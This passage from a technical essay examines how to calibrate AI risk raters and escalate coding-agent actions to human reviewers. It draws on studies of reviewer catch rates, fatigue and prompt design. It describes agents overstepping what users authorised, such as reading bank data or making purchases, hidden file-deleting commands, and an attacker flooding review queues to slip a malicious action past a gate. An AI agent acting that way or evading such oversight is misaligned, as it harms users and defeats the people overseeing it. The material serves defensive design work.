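3. **Test a strict cutoff.** Count the pairs whose confidence passes it and the errors among them, then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate.
4. **Relax the cutoff gradually.** Stop when the upper limit exceeds the target, and use the last cutoff that passed.

If the model makes *k* errors on *n* accepted pairs, the upper limit is the error rate *r* that solves

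$$P(\text{at most } k \text{ errors in } n \text{ cases}\mid r)=\delta$$

where *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose the target error rate and *δ* are both 10%:

| Confidence cutoff | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 7.8% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.75 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.4% | Fail |

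The method would use 0.85. The observed error rate at 0.75 is also below 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. The fixed order of testing also matters, because a developer who tried every cutoff and kept the most convenient one would be more likely to choose one that passed by luck.

Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people:

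| How the cutoff was set | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 100% | 0% |
| Confidence of 0.9, taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Observed error rate on the trusted sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Upper limit on the error rate | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The first three rows use GPT-4 alone. The last row uses a cascade that starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one whenever confidence is too low, so "escalate" in the title means going to a stronger model first. The rows are therefore not perfectly comparable, but a cutoff based on the observed error rate still missed the target about half the time, as we should expect from a method that aims exactly at the limit.

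The simulated annotators measure spread across prompts, and why they work is not obvious. With GPT-4 on general chat answers, they predicted agreement with people with an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.642 for the model's own probability. The AUROC was still 0.705 when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices in the prompts with random ones, so most of the gain there seems to come from varying the examples. On the summaries, the real choices mattered slightly more, with an AUROC of 0.755 compared with 0.734 for random ones.

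The method also tended to abstain on cases where human annotators disagreed more. On a sample of chat answers, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer when the method abstained, compared with 90.2% when it gave a verdict.

### Later methods

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a less demanding test. If *α* is the target error rate, a cutoff passes when the number of errors satisfies

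$$k\le \alpha n-1$$

With 300 accepted cases and a 10% target, this rule allows 29 errors, so the cutoff that failed in the example above, with 24 errors, would pass. The subtracted 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is an error. SCOPE's higher coverage comes with a weaker guarantee, because it keeps the error rate below the target only on average over many calibration samples, while *Trust or Escalate* limits how often a calibration sample leads to a bad cutoff. A developer who calibrates a gate once with SCOPE could easily get a cutoff that is somewhat too loose.

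With a 10% target, SCOPE's average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% on three sets of answer pairs. Cutoffs based on the observed error rate gave error rates as high as 12.4%. On one of those sets, SCOPE also accepted 24.6% of a small model's verdicts, compared with 10.2% for the observed-rate cutoff. Part of that gain came from a better measure of uncertainty. SCOPE runs the judge on each pair in both orders, averages the two probabilities and takes the entropy. For the same model and set, this measure had an AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.594 for simulated annotators, and it needs only two calls. A gate could do the same by presenting its risk labels in two orders.

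*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by the same three researchers, adds a step before the system abstains. When the judge is too uncertain about a factual answer, it searches the web and judges again, with a second cutoff. At a 20% error limit, this raised one judge's coverage on a set of search questions from 7% to 82%. The second cutoff is necessary because the search increased uncertainty in 14% to 29% of cases. The researchers left out the final human review and set aside the cases that remained uncertain.

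For a gate, the equivalent of a web search is looking up a fact, such as whether a backup exists. This seems the most useful idea from these methods because it doesn't take up a reviewer's time.

The same tests show how expensive a strict limit can be. These are the coverage figures for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, with searches allowed:

| Question set | 5% error limit | 10% error limit | 20% error limit |
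|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 81% |

A gate that allows actions with *p* below 2% needs a stricter limit than any of these. Current raters are probably more accurate on routine actions than this judge was on trivia, but coverage is still likely to fall sharply as the limit tightens.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a way to measure reliability without token probabilities. The system answers each question about ten times, and a person checks the most common answer for 50 to 100 questions. The reliability level is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number checked. If 95 of 100 are right, the level is 95/101, or 94.1%. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on school maths problems.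 Stopping the sampling once the result was clear halved the cost.

The reliability level describes a whole task, so it can help a developer decide whether to deploy a rater but not which actions to escalate. To reach a higher level of confidence, the method returns less common answers along with the most common one. If the only possible answers were "safe" and "risky", this would mean escalating every split vote, whether nine to one or five to five. Mouzouni also proves that when the most likely answer is wrong, extra samples make it look more certain. Despite the paper's title, the experiments used single questions rather than agent actions.

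### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the trusted sample. Strictly, the calibration cases and the new ones must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new tool, a model update or an attacker can break this assumption. Ordinary agent work can break it too, because actions within one session depend on one another. A developer learns much less from twenty deletions in the same session than from twenty in different sessions, so it is safer to draw the sample from many sessions.

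Some changes between calibration and use do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, and at least 90% of runs still met the target. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the web searches returned largely different pages when repeated about three months later, but the error rate stayed within the limit.

Changes in input format can badly miscalibrate a classifier. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers on unfamiliar inputs, such as agent trajectories and new written policies. For every public classifier tested, the average gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 30 percentage points on at least one type of input. A cutoff calibrated on chat messages may therefore be meaningless for shell commands.

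Searching for a cutoff can also invalidate the guarantee. The basic proof in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* covers a pair of cutoffs fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs and picks the one with the highest coverage. The researchers therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) builds such a correction into its main method, so a developer can use the same expert-labelled pilot data to approve several rules and choose the one that automates the most work.

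Even a valid guarantee may limit the wrong quantity. An overall error rate counts a missed danger and a wrong block equally, so a gate should have separate error limits for the actions it allows and those it blocks. Each limit also applies to an average, so a small group of actions can have a much higher error rate. Suppose a gate allows 9,000 actions of which 0.1% are dangerous and another 500 of which 20% are dangerous. Only 1.1% of all the allowed actions are dangerous, which satisfies a 2% limit, but reviewing the 500 would prevent losses ten times the cost of the review. The developer should therefore also check the error rate among the least certain actions that the gate still allows.

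Strict limits require many labels. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of allowed actions are dangerous, a person must check at least 149 of them and find no dangerous ones. The trusted sample must also include actions on which the raters agreed, or the calibration will miss their unanimous errors.

### Learned escalation in content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, compared a fitted model with simple measures of uncertainty for deciding which cases to escalate. A language model judged whether content broke a moderation rule. A second, much simpler model predicted whether that verdict was right, using the token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence and whether it had called the case inconclusive. The simple measures used only token probabilities: the top probability, the gap between the top two or the entropy. None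 of the methods used repeated samples.

On the text test set, which contained 150 wrong verdicts per model, the learned rule had the lowest published cost for all seven language models tested. The last two columns below follow from the published accuracy scores and escalation counts:

| Model | Never escalate | Best plain measure | Learned rule | Escalated verdicts that were wrong, plain | Escalated verdicts that were wrong, learned |
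|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $127 | $132 | $38 | 35% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | $127 | $74 | $51 | 45% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $127 | $74 | $41 | 48% | 67% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the learned rule caught about 105 errors with 148 reviews. The plain rule caught about 117 but needed 331 reviews, and its published cost was higher than the cost of never escalating.

The dollar figures exaggerate the benefit of both rules. The cost formula adds the cost of each error the system misses but also subtracts the cost of each error it catches, so it counts the same benefit twice. The study set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so escalation saves money only when more than 64% of the escalated verdicts are wrong. If each error is counted once, the learned rule costs roughly $118, $129 and $123 for the three models, which is about the same as never escalating. The plain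 measures cost between $160 and $207. The learned rule is still clearly better at choosing what to review, but reviews were too expensive in this setting for it to save much. The same improvement in selection would save far more at a gate where a missed danger costs 50 times as much as a review.

On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, the learned rule had a lower published cost than the best plain measure for six of nine models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, it cost $45, compared with $80 for the plain measures and $42 for never escalating. The training sets had about 3,500 examples for text and 800 for video, which may partly explain the weaker result on video.

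The language model could label a case inconclusive because evidence was missing or because a rule did not clearly cover it. Removing these labels from the learned rule noticeably raised costs for some models. A gate could offer its raters the same two options. It could then look up missing evidence automatically and send cases with an unclear rule to someone with the authority to interpret the policy.

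## Testing the rule when reviewers are few and tire

The cost calculation for an escalation rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. A developer can keep that assumption for a first test, which replays past actions to see whether choosing actions for review by the spread of their risk ratings works better than using signals that take less compute. If it does, the developer still has to find out how real reviewers handle the chosen actions.

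### Building the trusted sample

If 0.5% of actions are dangerous, a random sample of 2,000 contains about ten dangerous ones, which is too few to compare rules. Sampling some kinds of action more heavily than others gives more information for the same labelling effort. People could label every action whose ratings were widely spread and a random 2% of those whose ratings agreed, counting each action in the 2% sample 50 times to make up for the unlabelled ones. If they labelled no actions whose ratings agreed, they would miss the errors among them, and spread would seem to catch almost every error.

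The labels should come from people who have time to check and who can't see the ratings. Users' past approvals are a poor substitute because users approve many dangerous commands.

The coding tool Cursor has a gate like those of Claude Code and Codex. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes how Cursor tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of internal sessions. The team added synthetic cases, such as an agent reading secrets or touching production data, because the worst actions were too rare in normal use. Whenever they changed the categories in their policy, they had to update the labels. They also removed duplicates of common actions, which reduces labelling work but means that the sample no longer shows how rare dangerous actions are.

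Matched pairs are another useful addition. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 coding tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool. Raters that see only the request and the command get identical input for both twins, so the mean and spread of their ratings can separate the two only by luck. If a rule fails mostly on such pairs, the developer should give the raters more information instead of adjusting the formula.

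### Comparing rules at the same budget

A rule can always catch more dangerous actions by escalating more actions, so the comparison needs a fixed number of reviews. Suppose a team can carefully review 100 of every 10,000 actions. Each rule ranks the same 10,000 actions, and the developer counts the dangerous ones in each rule's top 100.

| Alternative to spread | How it fills the 100 places | What it means if spread does no better |
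|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Any 100 actions | Spread says nothing about danger |
| Mean rating | Highest mean first | The gate can use the mean of the same ratings |
| One model's stated confidence | Lowest confidence first | One call per action is enough |
| Fixed list of action types | Deletions, payments and other listed types first | The gate may not need raters at all |

The mean rating is the hardest of these baselines to beat in a fair comparison, because a gate that measures spread has already collected the ratings needed to compute the mean. The developer should also test a ranking that combines the mean and the spread, such as one from the fitted model described earlier.

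A single model's stated confidence may be easier to beat. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model sort 120 agent tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete data. In a simulation where a user had banned one category, 14% of the tools in that category got past the ban. Sending tools with a stated confidence below 0.6 to a person reduced this only to 11% and raised the share of other tools stopped or queried unnecessarily from 4% to 7%. Yan also ran the model ten times on each of 20 tools. Its labels for what a tool does changed between runs for five of the ten difficult tools and none of the ten clear ones, and some of the unstable tools had a stated confidence above 0.6. Repeated ratings can therefore reveal uncertainty that stated confidence misses, though Yan did not check whether the unstable labels were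 wrong more often.

For each rule, the developer should report the dangerous actions the agent still carried out, the safe actions the rule escalated, and the total cost, including calls to the raters. A dangerous action counts as caught only if the gate would otherwise have allowed it, so escalating a database wipe that the gate already blocks doesn't count.

When the sample contains few dangerous actions, a small difference between rules is weak evidence that one is better. Suppose spread catches eight dangerous actions that the mean misses, and the mean catches three that spread misses. If the two rules were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time.

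### What a low base rate does to the queue

Suppose 50 of 10,000 actions, or 0.5%, are dangerous. If a rule escalates a share *d* of the dangerous actions and a share *f* of the safe ones, the share of escalated actions that are dangerous is

$$\frac{0.005\,d}{0.005\,d+0.995\,f}$$

The losses below use the earlier figures of 50 for a missed danger and 1 for a review, and still assume a perfect reviewer. Allowing every action would give a loss of 2,500.

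| Rule | *d* | *f* | Dangerous actions escalated | Safe actions escalated | Share dangerous | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak spread signal | 24% | 10% | 12 | 995 | 1.2% | 2,907 |
| Strong spread signal | 60% | 10% | 30 | 995 | 2.9% | 2,025 |
| Claude Code classifier, first stage | 93.4% | 8.5% | 47 | 846 | 5.2% | 1,057 |
| Claude Code classifier, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 42 | 40 | 51% | 506 |

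The spread rows are illustrations, corresponding to AUROCs of roughly 0.65 and 0.85 if the signal follows a normal curve. The panels described earlier detected their own errors with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.74, so the weak signal is probably more realistic. Escalating actions based on the weak signal is worse overall than having no review, even with a perfect reviewer, because 99 of every 100 escalated actions are safe. At this base rate, *d* must be at least four times *f* for the average review to be worthwhile.

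The classifier's rates come from Anthropic's March 2026 account. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first one flags. Adding the second stage lets more dangerous actions through but shrinks the queue from about 890 actions to about 80. In Claude Code the classifier blocks flagged actions instead of escalating them, so the table shows what would happen if a person reviewed them. The table's figures also depend on the assumption that the 50 dangerous actions resemble the 52 real cases on which Anthropic measured misses. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

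### How often people catch dangerous actions

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to its post announcing auto mode as the default. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer who saw all 10,000 actions in the example would approve 99.5% of them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when a dialogue contains something to consider.

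Anthropic also directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

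These figures come from a company testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. People working on their own code may look more carefully, but real dangers are also less obvious than a planted one. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, because the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

In the published counts, testers caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed and 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked. They were therefore worse at catching the commands that the classifier had also missed, which is discouraging for a gate that relies on a person to correct its raters.

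People did better in Yan's study, where 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. Another group saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven oversteps, and blocked 53.9% of them. Shortening the queue led people to spend longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but they didn't block more oversteps. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

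Asking too often also makes people switch the gate off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI found a sizable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". Experience does not seem to protect against this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not.

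To ask people for approval less often, OpenAI gave Codex an automatic reviewer, with which it stops for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped and approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% could be false alarms or dangers that the users missed, and approval records can't distinguish the two. Cursor's gate blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. Neither company has published how well people decide the few cases that still reach them.

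### The threshold for an imperfect reviewer

Suppose reviewers catch a share *c* of the dangerous actions they see and never reject a safe one. With the earlier symbols (*p* for the chance of danger, and *M*, *B* and *R* for the costs of a miss, a wrong block and a review), a review now has an expected cost of *R* + *p*(1 − *c*)*M*, because some dangers still get through. Allowing the action costs *pM*, so a review is better only when

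$$p>\frac{R}{cM}$$

With *R* = 1, *M* = 50 and *c* = 0.136, the threshold rises from 2% to about 15%. It would be about 12% at the start of a session, when testers caught 17%, and would rise to 40% after 50 prompts.

A weak reviewer also makes blocking more attractive. A review beats a block only when

$$p<\frac{B-R}{B+(1-c)M}$$

With *B* = 5, the two limits are:

| Dangers that reviewers catch | Review beats allowing above | Review beats blocking below |
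|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 80% |
| 50% | 4% | 13% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 13.6% | 14.7% | 8.3% |

In the last row there is no value of *p* at which a review is the best choice. The gate should allow actions below 9.1%, where the two automatic decisions cost the same, and block those above it. In general, a review is worth having for some actions only if

$$c>\frac{R}{B}+\frac{R}{M}$$

which is 22% here. The requirement depends mostly on *B*. If a wrong block held up a product release and cost 50 instead of 5, a reviewer who caught just over 4% of dangers could be worth asking.

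This helps explain why the commercial gates block actions instead of escalating them. Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials, so a wrong block usually does little harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A wrong block may do more harm there, and a reviewer is more likely to pay attention.

Applying the same 13.6% catch rate to the 10,000 actions raises the total loss for the strong spread signal to 3,321, which is worse than the 2,500 for allowing everything. To match allowing everything, a rule would have to escalate dangerous actions at 34 times the rate of safe ones. Escalating everything that the full Claude Code classifier flags would reduce the loss to 2,299, but blocking those actions would reduce it to 624.

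### Simulating a reviewer who tires

So far *c* has been constant, but it may depend on how many actions the gate escalates. Turan examined this using the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier. Some of the study's results are measured and others are assumed, so they deserve different amounts of trust.

Turan measured agreement by having a language model label the actions in three roles, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The model labeled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious role. The majority label matched the reference label on 74% of actions, but one person had assigned the reference labels. No human reviewers took part, so the result shows how far a prompt can shift a model's tolerance for risk and only suggests that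 people would differ too.

The reviewer's fatigue is an assumption. After *ℓ* reviews, the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\ 1-0.02\max(0,\ \ell-C)\bigr)$$

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each one, and is down to 20% after 65. Turan used real risk scores from Claude Haiku to decide which actions to escalate, then counted the dangerous actions that got through:

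| Reviews before tiring | Best share to escalate | Dangers let through at the best share | Dangers let through if the gate escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three cases, because routine actions used up attention that the dangerous ones needed. Turan acknowledges that the formula makes a result like this likely from the start. The 64% to 72% range also shouldn't serve as a target, because an ordinary gate would have fewer risky actions and the best share to escalate would be far lower. Reviewers tire from the number of actions they review, so it makes more sense to set the budget as a count per person per session than as a percentage.

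The simulated reviewer seems unrealistically good compared with Anthropic's testers. Even when exhausted, it catches 20% of dangers, while the testers caught 13.6% on average. The relative decline is similar, at 80% in the simulation and about 70% among the testers, but the testers started at 17% rather than 100%. If real reviewers catch so few dangers even when fresh, shortening the queue won't be enough.

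Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. A gate that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions, while a gate that escalated 26% never let it through until there were about 100 routine actions. A gate based on spread could have a similar weakness, since an attacker might fill the queue with harmless actions worded to make the raters disagree.

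### Whether a person can settle the disagreement

A single value of *c* also hides differences between actions. A user can easily say whether they meant to delete the remote branches, but is unlikely to work out what a compiled program will do.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, studied this problem for answers to questions. They scored each answer by

$$\text{review value}=\frac{r\,c\,h}{q}$$

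where *r* is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, *c* is how readily a reviewer could correct it, *h* is its impact and *q* is the cost of reviewing it. For a gate, these become *p*, the catch rate for that particular action, *M* and *R*. The value is then *pcM*/*R*, and the threshold above is the point where it equals 1.

Their test used 720 answers based on financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone found 142 wrong answers, and ranking by review value found 144. But only about 43 of the wrong answers found by risk ranking could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 of those found by review-value ranking. After review, 88.1% of all wrong answers remained uncorrected with risk ranking and 71.6% with review-value ranking.

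The advantage depends on good estimates of *c*. Park and colleagues set these estimates by hand for each type of error, and the advantage disappeared when they raised the underlying scores by 0.2. The researchers used synthetic wrong answers, and a fixed rule rather than human reviewers determined which errors were correctable. The experiment shows that a ranking can be good at finding errors and still waste most of the reviews, but it doesn't estimate what people can correct.

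Who should resolve a disagreement depends on why the ratings differ. If facts are missing, a program can look them up. If the action itself is contested, it should go to someone with the authority to decide. If the raters disagree about what the user authorised, the user is the best person to ask. Human review may help most here, since most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misread consent. If the policy is unclear, the developer should rewrite it. Cursor uses repeated ratings to find unclear policies. When its classifier allowed a test case six times and blocked it four times, Gomes and McPeak usually found that the policy or prompt was underspecified, and they tightened it. This use of within-model spread takes up no reviewer's time when the agent runs.

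### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer who sees only the command may know less than the raters did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

*Shall We Approve?* tests a remedy. The system runs each command in a sandbox without network access, records what it does, and undoes the changes if the approver blocks it. The approvers in these tests were language models:

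| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the approver could avoid harm only by also blocking most of the safe commands. The report of effects was usually under one kilobyte, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. The method can't safely try out a payment or an email. Nobody has tested whether the report helps people as much as models, but a short list of changed files is easier to read than a script. A gate could also give the report to the raters first, which might resolve some disagreements before anyone has to review them.

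Showing reviewers the panel's votes may do harm. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied trivia teams that gave their own answer and then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores. When one AI supported a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. When people and AI disagreed, picking the answer by the AI's stated confidence did little better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful and helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

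Showing reviewers arguments on both sides also seems better than showing them a verdict. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal online posts under the right legal provision. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against several provisions chose more accurately than those who saw one recommendation with a reason. People who saw the single recommendation were faster when the AI was right.

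For a dangerous enough action, the gate could collect the reviewer's decision before showing any ratings. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared giving people AI advice with having the person and the AI judge independently, with a tie-breaker when they disagreed. The independent method was generally more accurate, but it needs an extra decision for each disagreement.

None of these studies showed people a disagreement among risk ratings, but together they suggest how to present one. In the earlier example, the panel split four to two over whether a code branch was shared. The prompt could state that the command will replace 14 commits, nine of them by other people, and ask whether the user meant to remove those. It would leave out the four-to-two vote and the average rating, which might reassure the user without helping them decide.

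### Measuring the catch rate

A developer can estimate *c* the same way as Anthropic, by occasionally replacing the text of a real prompt with a dangerous command that never runs. Each test's position in the session should be random, so that differences between fast and slow users don't look like fatigue. Reviewers should know about these tests, and the tests should be rare enough that people don't treat every odd command as one.

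Randomly assigning reviewers to different prompt formats then shows whether a format helps. Detecting an improvement from 14% to 25% takes about 200 inserted commands per format, so a small team may need months or a paid study. The same method can compare queues chosen by the spread of the ratings with equally long queues chosen by their mean. The inserted commands should include some on which the raters disagree and some on which they wrongly agree, because a reviewer who catches the obviously dangerous commands may still miss those on which the raters disagreed.
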